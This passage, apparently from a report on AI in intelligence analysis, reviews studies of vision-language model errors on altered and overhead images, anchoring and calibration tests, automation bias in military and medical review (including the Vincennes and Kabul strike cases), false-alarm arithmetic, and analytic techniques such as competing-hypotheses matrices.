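GPT-5 scored 31% overall on the same questions and 85% on the chess positions. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on this set of pictures. That score is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 31%, because it seems to include yes-or-no questions. The pictures have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

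A new set of pictures gives a better idea of progress. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and the other altered to show, for example, a rabbit with four ears. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of alterations, including to medical scans, and its questions mentioned what is normally true, which made the test harder.

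| Study | Model | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five | 100% | 17% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 | 92% | 50% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 48% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Not given separately | 65% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78% | 47% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 47% |

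People scored 98% on Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures, but that score uses the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse. The models had their reasoning mode switched off in the main test, and none of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The weakness has probably shrunk since 2025, but it was still present in mid-2026 models.

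Models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the researchers had removed a part, such as one of four legs, and in 22% to 36% when the researchers had added one. This matters to intelligence analysts because the signs that an army has left a site are often absences, such as an empty yard or a dismantled watchtower.

Lan and colleagues tested six models on pictures of unexpected objects in familiar places, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope. They asked whether each of the two objects was visible in the original picture and in the altered one, and counted a case as correct only if all four answers were right. The models averaged 4% and the best scored 10%, while random guessing would score 6%. The researchers had kept only cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so these results don't show how often models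 make such errors in everyday use. However, the other five models were not used to select the cases and also did badly.

The same study included questions that no picture could answer, such as what is inside a closed box, which is much like asking what happens under a roof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "unknown" in 58% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11%.

### Warnings, cropping and pointing

Telling a model to look carefully does little. The table shows how much several changes raised average accuracy on altered pictures.

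| Change | Study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to assume anything from prior knowledge | Vo and colleagues | 1.9 |
| Asking it to double-check its answer | Vo and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Warning it that some images are altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4.3 |
| Switching on reasoning mode (four models) | Alzahrani and colleagues | 3.8 |
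| Removing or replacing the background | Vo and colleagues | 21.1 |

Removing the background helped most, but the analyst has to know which part of the image matters before cropping it. Cropping also discards evidence, and an analyst may learn more about a building from a queue at its gate than from its roof. Sun and colleagues found that crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models, or made them worse.

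Some models can mark the location of each item before counting. Moondream-2B, a very small model that always does this in its counting mode, gave the right count for 74% of the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' test. People who saw the pictures for half a second scored 70%, and the five leading models scored far lower. Moondream-2B scored only 2% on the game boards, so marking locations does not prevent errors on every kind of image. It does let an analyst check each marked location against the picture.

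### Objects that the setting suggests

A model can also report something that is not in the picture. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from ordinary photographs. One model reported a nonexistent bench in a scene with zebras and trees, and a model describing a baseball game wrote that a player was about to catch a ball that was not in the photograph.

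Overhead images produce similar errors. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiled 2,023 questions about satellite and aerial pictures. One model mistook a greyscale picture for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland. Another described a railway station as a large industrial complex and called the main building a warehouse or factory, citing its size and the windows along its sides. The analyst who writes "vehicle repair" after seeing wide doors and a yard makes the same leap from appearance to function.

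Examples like these do not show how often such errors occur, but Zhou and colleagues report that their remedies raised the share of answers without invented or false content by up to 21.6 percentage points. At least about a fifth of the answers from the model that improved most must therefore have contained such content before the change. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, and some asked about things that were not in the picture, such as the position of a nonexistent ship.

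*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined models' reasoning as well as their answers. The researchers gave models 371 questions about overhead images and had three other models judge whether the picture supported each statement. Unsupported claims about objects were among the main factual errors, and they tended to accompany faulty reasoning. The researchers suggest that an early mistake spreads through the steps that follow. This closely resembles the chain of inferences that began with tanker trucks in Iraq.

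The judges were also vision-language models and may have shared some of the same priors. When two judges agreed, the third agreed with them in 79% to 93% of cases, but agreement would also be high if all three made the same mistake. The researchers did compare a random sample of the verdicts with human ones. Their method of finding and enlarging the relevant area reduced the errors by about 10%.

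*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model described a swing with a triangular roof where none was visible. An analyst who relied on that description might mistake a military yard for a playground. In another example, the model overlooked vehicles entering a car park.

An older test design can measure how much the setting contributes to a model's wrong answers. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) asked models yes-or-no questions about objects missing from a picture. Some of these objects were random, while others often appear alongside the objects that were present. An analyst could adapt this test by collecting pictures of empty military depot yards and asking whether each contains a truck, then whether it contains a boat. If the model wrongly answers yes for trucks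 in 20% of pictures and for boats in 3%, about 17 percentage points of the truck error rate come from the association between depots and trucks.

### Anchoring on an earlier estimate

Text can also create expectations. In an anchoring experiment, researchers supply a number that should have little or no effect on the answer and measure how far the answer moves towards it.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested models on a classic business problem in which a shop must decide how much to stock before it knows the demand. Average demand was 150, but the most profitable order could be as high as 225 when each sale earned a lot. The models' orders stayed close to 150. In one case where the best choice was to order little, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many, compared with 59 for people in earlier research. GPT-4 is an old model, and a stock order differs greatly from an intelligence estimate,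 but the result shows that a model can have a human bias more strongly than people do.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to be less affected by anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in simulated price negotiations. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy tested, although none removed it completely.

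An agency can measure the effect on its own material. It gives a model the same file twice, in separate conversations, with a different earlier estimate each time:

anchoring = (answer after high estimate − answer after low estimate) ÷ (high estimate − low estimate)

If the earlier estimates are 80% and 20% and the model answers 63% and 45%, its answers differ by 18 points and the estimates by 60, so the score is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3. If the agency picked the earlier estimates at random and this is stated in the file, the correct score is 0. If they came from a colleague with additional information, the model should move somewhat towards them, so a score above 0 is not always an error.

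### Order, contrary evidence and repetition

These anchoring experiments did not use intelligence reports or compare models with working analysts. They also do not show whether a model gives too much weight to whatever it reads first, too little to reports that contradict its view, or extra weight to a report when it receives it again. An agency can test for each error by changing one thing in a file and comparing the model's answer with the correct one, which Bayes' rule gives.

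| Possible error | What differs between the two versions | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect | The same independent reports, in reverse order | The same probability |
| Discounting contrary evidence | One report for the hypothesis, or an equally strong one against it | Odds that move by the same factor in opposite directions |
| Double counting | One report, or that report plus two rewordings labelled as coming from the same source | The same probability |

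Comparing the change in a model's odds with the stated likelihood ratio shows whether it discounts contrary evidence. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that the hall is still an army workshop. It then receives the photograph of the empty yard, with a stated likelihood ratio of 0.25, and lowers its estimate to 75%, or 3 to 1. Dividing the new odds by the old gives 0.75 rather than 0.25, so the photograph had much less influence than it should have. Given a photograph with a ratio of 4 in favour of the workshop, the same model goes from 80% to 94%, which is almost exactly right. This model gives supporting evidence its full weight but contrary evidence too little.

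The agency needs to run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the file hasn't changed. It should also test the model on the repeated reports with the source labels removed. No model can establish from unlabelled reports that two of them came from one informant, and the analysts who read Curveball's reports had the same difficulty. But a good model's answer should include the possibility that the reports share a source.

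### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Vo and colleagues ran two of the models they tested five times on the altered pictures and asked for a confidence level with their answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7's stated confidence averaged 98%, but it was right 16% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 85% and was right 20% of the time.

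This error is very large, but models are not always overconfident. GPT-5 answered far more of the dated financial facts correctly than it marked as known, and when the Canadian intelligence analysts erred, they were also mostly too cautious.

Average calibration can also look good while a model is badly wrong about exceptions. Suppose 1% of a model's cases are unusual, and it is right about all the ordinary ones and 18% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is about 99%, so stating 98% confidence in every answer would seem slightly cautious. But 98% is far too confident for the unusual cases, which may be the ones where a strike would hit a clinic. Anyone checking calibration needs to score those cases separately.

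### A paired-image test for the truck workshop

An agency could build a set of paired images to test whether a model notices that a workshop has become a clinic.

The agency collects 100 satellite images of known army workshops. It copies each image and paints a red cross on the roof in the copy, leaving everything else unchanged. It then shows the model one image at a time, each in a new conversation, because a model that saw both versions together might spot the edit by comparing them. For each image, the agency asks, "What is this building most likely used for?"

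The model correctly identifies 90 of the 100 original buildings as workshops. The agency sets the other 10 pairs aside, because a changed answer means little if the original answer was already wrong. The answers to the altered versions of the remaining 90 are:

| Answer to the altered image | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical facility (follows the evidence) | 54 | 60% |
| Army workshop (follows the expectation) | 27 | 30% |
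| Anything else | 9 | 10% |

The main result is the share of answers that changed as they should:

54 ÷ 90 = 60%

With 90 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Sun and colleagues sort answers in a similar way, and they keep "anything else" as a separate category because a remedy may only replace the familiar wrong answer with a vague one. Overall accuracy would be misleading here. If the model was also right about 4 of the 10 altered images that the agency set aside, it was right about 148 of all 200 images, or 74%, even though it failed to recognise 40% of the clinics in the main comparison.

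The agency also needs control pairs, in which it paints something irrelevant on the roof, such as a grey patch, and the model's answer should stay the same. Without controls, a model that answered "medical facility" whenever it detected editing would get a perfect score. Suppose the model wrongly changes its answer to "medical facility" in 10% of the control pairs.

At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 supposed workshops are now clinics with a red cross on the roof, the model would identify 12 of them and still call 6 workshops. It would also label about 98 real workshops as medical facilities, so only 12 of the 110 buildings it flagged would be clinics. That may still be acceptable, because checking 110 buildings is much easier than checking 1,000.

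A second question, "Is there a symbol on the roof?", helps explain the 27 answers of "army workshop". If the model answers no, it has missed the symbol, and an enlarged image may help. If it answers yes but still identifies the building as a workshop, a larger image probably won't help, and the agency could instead use software to send every building with a symbol to a person for review.

The result applies only to clinics with a red cross on the roof. Most clinics have nothing so obvious, so the agency should make other pairs with a queue at the gate, an ambulance or a playground. It should also make pairs by removing something, such as the army trucks, because Alzahrani and colleagues found that models were worse at noticing removals. Adding real images of buildings before and after they changed use would show whether the results depend on artificial editing.

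### Where models differ from human analysts

The models' errors in these experiments look like human errors, but *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour is not evidence of similar underlying processes. A remedy that works for people therefore needs testing again on models. For example, more time greatly improved people's answers about the altered animals, but when Vo and colleagues compared models' answers by length of reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then fell.

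Asking a model again is also less useful than asking a second analyst, who may have different experience and therefore different priors. Copies of a model all have the same priors. Over five runs, the two models that Vo and colleagues tested gave their most common answer 93% of the time, and at least one of the five answers was correct in only 27% of cases.

A human analyst who reports an ambulance in a photograph has usually seen something there and can point to it. A model may report one because ambulances are common outside clinics, and may also produce supporting details. In *ReactBench* (2026), models claimed that objects researchers had removed were still there, and cited visual evidence for them. The researchers then had a language model classify the causes, but they had already told it that learned associations produced the false evidence, so its classification cannot prove that they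 did.

In the polygon experiment, when a mark on the image led Qwen2.5 to a wrong answer, its explanation usually didn't mention the mark. A model's explanation may be equally unreliable when the objects are real. Analysts can also be mistaken about their own reasons, so their explanations aren't proof either. Either way, it is safer to check the claimed object in the picture than to judge how convincing the explanation sounds.

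Models are much easier to test than human analysts. An analyst who has seen the first picture of a pair will remember it when judging the second. Fischhoff needed separate groups of students to measure hindsight for the same reason. An agency can show a model each picture in a new conversation, with no trace of the other, and repeat the test hundreds of times. The agency must run the test again whenever the supplier updates the model, because the old results may no longer apply.

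## Reviewing what a machine or a colleague has concluded

A reviewer who sees only a conclusion can do little more than accept or reject it. To catch an error, the reviewer normally has to check the evidence, and even that may not be enough. Two American military inquiries describe teams that had good evidence in front of them and still killed civilians.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

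On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting small Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire only about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its radar data and its operators' actions, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the tapes.

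According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the sensor data were accurate. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The first mistake came from a separate display, on which the identification supervisor briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. As the airliner flew on, the display kept reading signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

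After that, several of the crew were convinced that they were tracking an F-14. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

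The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on as fact. He could have corrected them by glancing at the screen in front of him, but he told investigators he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Three others also believed the aircraft was descending, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody changed the aircraft's label.

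The Navy's report contradicts some later accounts that blame the crew for rejecting a correct answer from the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner. According to the report, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and an operator had labelled this one "unknown-assumed enemy". The data pointed towards an airliner, but a person had to draw that conclusion, and military aircraft can transmit civilian codes too. Checking was also harder because the large shared screens could not show altitude.

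Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, given the other signs of danger and the lack of time. Crowe had originally told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

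Interviews alone would probably have supported that false account. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship's report gave the same figure. The tapes show the airliner at 7,800 feet only after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

### Eight hours of surveillance in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Lack of time cannot fully explain the mistake, because American forces had watched their target, an aid worker named Zamarai Ahmadi, for about eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified him as a threat and followed his car through the city. The military suspected that he was loading explosives, but The New York Times later found that he had been loading containers of water.

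Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it.

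Watching someone for longer can make this worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose observers begin with a 10% suspicion that a driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 9. They then see him do five ordinary things, each as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber. The likelihood ratio is 1 each time, so their suspicion should stay at 10%. If they treat each act as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds rise to 32 to 9, or about 78%.

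*Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that the strike team had to assess within hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). He also knew that children had died, so he knew what to look for. This is a fair defence of the people who missed a child in the last two minutes, but a weaker one for the hours before. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which of Ahmadi's actions misled the team.

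### How often people follow wrong advice

In both cases people relied too much on their own expectations or on a colleague's word. Automation bias produces similar errors when the advice comes from a machine. People may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

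People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people too trusting. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got them all wrong. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how many errors it caused.

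Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, and the paper's adjusted estimates are that wrong advice misled cadets in about 8% of cases and the public in 18%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

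The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. If half of the advice was right, rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting about 90% of the correct advice. That is hard to believe of cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help.

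### Doctors reviewing AI readings

Medicine offers clearer evidence, because researchers can establish which images show disease. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms.

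| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated normal, no AI | False-alarm scans rated normal, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies but did not fully protect the radiologists reading mammograms. The percentages for the brain scans are based on only 30 readings per group, so the finding of "no effect" among the most experienced readers is tentative.

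Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while experts doing tasks close to their real work showed little or no automation bias.

Even advice that sometimes misleads people can improve their average performance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback on X-rays raised readers' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same however often the AI was wrong, the feedback would help on average as long as the AI was right more often than:

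4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26, or 26% of the time

For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the break-even point is 42%. But an average is a poor guide when one kind of error, such as mistaking a clinic for an army workshop, does far more harm than another.

In breast screening, a second radiologist often checks the first one's reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a radiologist did the first reading. The odds that the second reader would correct an error were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Telling second readers whether an AI or a radiologist had read first also raised their correction rate, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

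Second readers may have been more suspicious of the AI, or its errors may have been easier to see. They corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. They also dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (81%) than when a radiologist did (85%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers removed.

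Second readers agreed with a human first reader in 93% of cases and with the AI in 80%. A colleague's conclusions may therefore need as much scrutiny as a machine's, as they did on the Vincennes.

### Errors that a reviewer can see, and the use of explanations

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The source table was on the same screen. Reviewers caught 82% of the misprints and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. One correct figure looked wrong to people who did not know those rules, and only 21% accepted it.

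A person checking a target folder has the same difficulty. They can catch a mistyped digit by comparing coordinates with a database, but they need to know the method and the city to judge whether street numbers are a sound way to locate a building.

People also rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to make the extra effort of typing in the right one. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already trying hard or the bonus was small. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures.

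According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model calls the hall at the edge of the town a clinic and draws a box around an ambulance, a reviewer can check the box in seconds. A paragraph about the hall's "typical military layout" may sound convincing but gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

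AI output can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined cases in which trainee radiologists changed their confidence but not their rating of the image. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

Confidence scores help reviewers only if high scores are right more often than low ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was nearly certain of its answers about the altered pictures, but most of them were wrong, so its confidence would have falsely reassured a reviewer. General warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they had been told the system was unreliable.

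A more promising method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A reviewer would look at the image of the hall and write down its likely use before opening the database entry or the model's report. This might have helped the Minab reviewers, who seem to have started from an existing label. It takes longer because the reviewer must repeat the analysis. A second model could do some of that work, but only if it did not share the first one's errors.

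### Why most alarms can be false

The time needed for review depends heavily on how rare missile sites are. Suppose a detector searches 10,000 places, 100 of which are missile sites. It finds 90% of the sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other places.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other places | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

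Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right:

90 ÷ 585 = 15%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99. The alarm is strong evidence, but real sites are so rare that most alarms are false. Someone who hears that the detector "finds 90% of sites" may assume that 90% of its alarms are right.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking all 585 takes 97.5 hours, or about two and a half weeks for one analyst. That is 65 minutes for each real site among the alarms. Examining all 10,000 places would take 1,667 hours, so the detector is still very useful. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would leave 288 alarms and cut the work to 48 hours.

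Such a list can make analysts too trusting or too suspicious. An analyst who approves every alarm will pass 495 false ones, while one who rejects them all will be right 85% of the time but find no real sites. Suppose a careful analyst recognises 90% of the real sites and approves 10% of the false alarms. The analyst will approve about 131 places, of which 81 (62%) are real, and will reject nine real sites in addition to the ten that the detector missed.

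The ten missed sites are among the 9,415 places without an alarm, so a reviewer who sees only the alarms cannot find them. An analyst would have to examine about 940 of the places without an alarm, on average, to find one missed site, which would take about 157 hours.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled the same trade-off for alerts about computer attacks. When analysts could review all the alerts instead of 12% of them, the rate of false alarms that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. The share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts in the model were right only 90% of the time.

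In practice, review may remove far fewer false alarms. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that AI tools for finding lung nodules had false-positive rates of 5.8% to 27.6% before radiologists checked their findings and 2.4% to 12.6% afterwards. Breast cancer is also rare among women who attend screening. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a cancer rate of 0.6%, only about 3% of recalls for further tests were for cancer, whoever had read first.

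Public accuracy figures for the Maven Smart System are too old and too vague for this calculation. In tests reported in 2024, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures do not separate missed objects from false alarms, and no newer public figures seem to have replaced them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, but that does not establish that the software was the cause.

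Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff. Some of the plans were wrong, and a general said people would still have to make sure all of them were viable. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 104 analysts a full eight-hour day, and 50 analysts would have less than five minutes for each target.

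## Choosing checks and testing whether they catch errors

An agency with five minutes for each target cannot run every check, so it needs to know which error each check can catch and whether the check works. Intelligence services have taught some of these checks for decades, but researchers have tested few of them properly.

### The American analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies and sets the rules for their written analysis. Its *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and informed by all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards, four of which address failures in the cases above.

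| What the analyst must do | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources, including their age and whether they are still current | The outdated entry for the school in Minab |
| Explain how uncertain a judgement is, and why | The chain of inferences from tanker trucks in Iraq |
| Separate information from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | The street numbers in Belgrade |
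| Assess plausible alternatives | The paper nobody wrote on whether Saddam had destroyed his weapons |

The other five standards concern relevance, clear argument, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visual material. According to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*, they date from 2007, and the director approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023.

The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. These definitions help readers, but readers still have to combine the probabilities when an argument has several steps. If an argument has four steps, each "likely" given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is between 0.55^4 and 0.8^4, or between 9% and 41%. On the directive's scale, that makes the conclusion "unlikely" or "very unlikely", unless other evidence supports it.

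Agencies must regularly review their reports against the standards, and ODNI has a rating scale for doing so. The consultant van Gelder (2019) questioned whether different raters would give a report the same score and whether the score measures quality. A high score is reassuring only if high-scoring reports are right more often, which a reviewer can't know when a report is published.

The directive governs "analytic products", a term that fits a written assessment much better than a category code in a target database. An analyst who wrote a paper on the Minab naval base would have had to mention the age of the information, but planners used a database entry rather than a paper.

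### Listing assumptions and assigning someone to disagree

Listing key assumptions brings out claims that nobody has thought to question. For the hall that used to be a truck workshop, the list might include "the army has not left since the last observation" and "the trucks in the yard belong to the army". The analyst then asks what evidence would show each assumption to be false, and whether anyone has looked for it. In Belgrade, the list would have had to include "numbers on parallel streets run in parallel", which a colleague who knew the city could have rejected at once.

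The evidence that such lists help is indirect. In a review of research relevant to intelligence analysis, the US National Academies noted that people easily find reasons for an explanation they favour, but can produce reasons against it when required to. A procedure for physicians uses this ability to reduce hindsight bias.

In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training against common biases also improved people's forecasts by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. The improvement was in the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened. The gain is modest, but few remedies take so little time. The training covered several methods, so the result does not show which of them helped.

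Assigned dissent, or devil's advocacy, gives one person the job of arguing against the group. It addresses conformity and can protect someone with real doubts. The CIA analyst whose director accused him of "making waves" over Curveball might have fared better if objecting had been his job.

However, an assigned dissenter will object whether the judgement is right or wrong, so the fact that they objected has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the content of the objection can count as evidence, such as a wall across the route the trailers supposedly took. The same applies when the dissenter is a language model. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) recommends that such a model retrieve documents to support its counterarguments, which would at least give the group something to check. It also acknowledges that current systems cannot fully follow a live discussion.

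### Competing hypotheses in a matrix

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer explained in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It targets confirmation bias by making the analyst compare every piece of evidence with every hypothesis, instead of collecting support for one.

The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks each cell as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I). The favoured hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. For the hall, the matrix might look like this:

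| Evidence | Army workshop | Clinic | Civilian warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide doors and a walled yard | C | C | C |
| Four-year-old database entry, "workshop" | C | C | C |
| Two trucks in the yard | C | C | C |
| Thirty people waiting at the gate | I | C | I |
| Ambulance parked by the wall | I | C | I |
| Total inconsistent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An analyst who believed in the workshop could have cited the first three rows as support, but they fit the other hypotheses too, so they don't show which is right. This lesson could have helped the CIA's analysts in 2002, when they gave so much weight to the fact that Iraq's aluminium tubes would fit a centrifuge.

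The matrix favours the clinic, but it leaves out how probable each hypothesis was at the start. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that the method departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses are much more probable than others beforehand.

To see the difference, leave the warehouse aside and suppose that 98% of such halls are still workshops and 2% are now clinics. A queue is 12 times as likely at a clinic, and an ambulance 5 times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds of a clinic are:

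(2 ÷ 98) × 12 × 5 = 1.22, or 55%

But an accident at a workshop could bring both an ambulance and a crowd. If the ambulance adds nothing once the analyst has seen the queue, the odds are only 0.24, a probability of about 20%. The matrix gives the same totals whether or not the ambulance adds anything. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that going through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on each other.

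Even a 20% chance of hitting a clinic would be far too high. The matrix overstates the case in this example, but it would still have made the analyst look again.

### Trials of the method, and what did better

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on working analysts. One group, recently trained in ACH, used it to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. A control group from the same cohort had no ACH training and could work as they liked. The ACH group was marginally less accurate than the control group, and its probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often.

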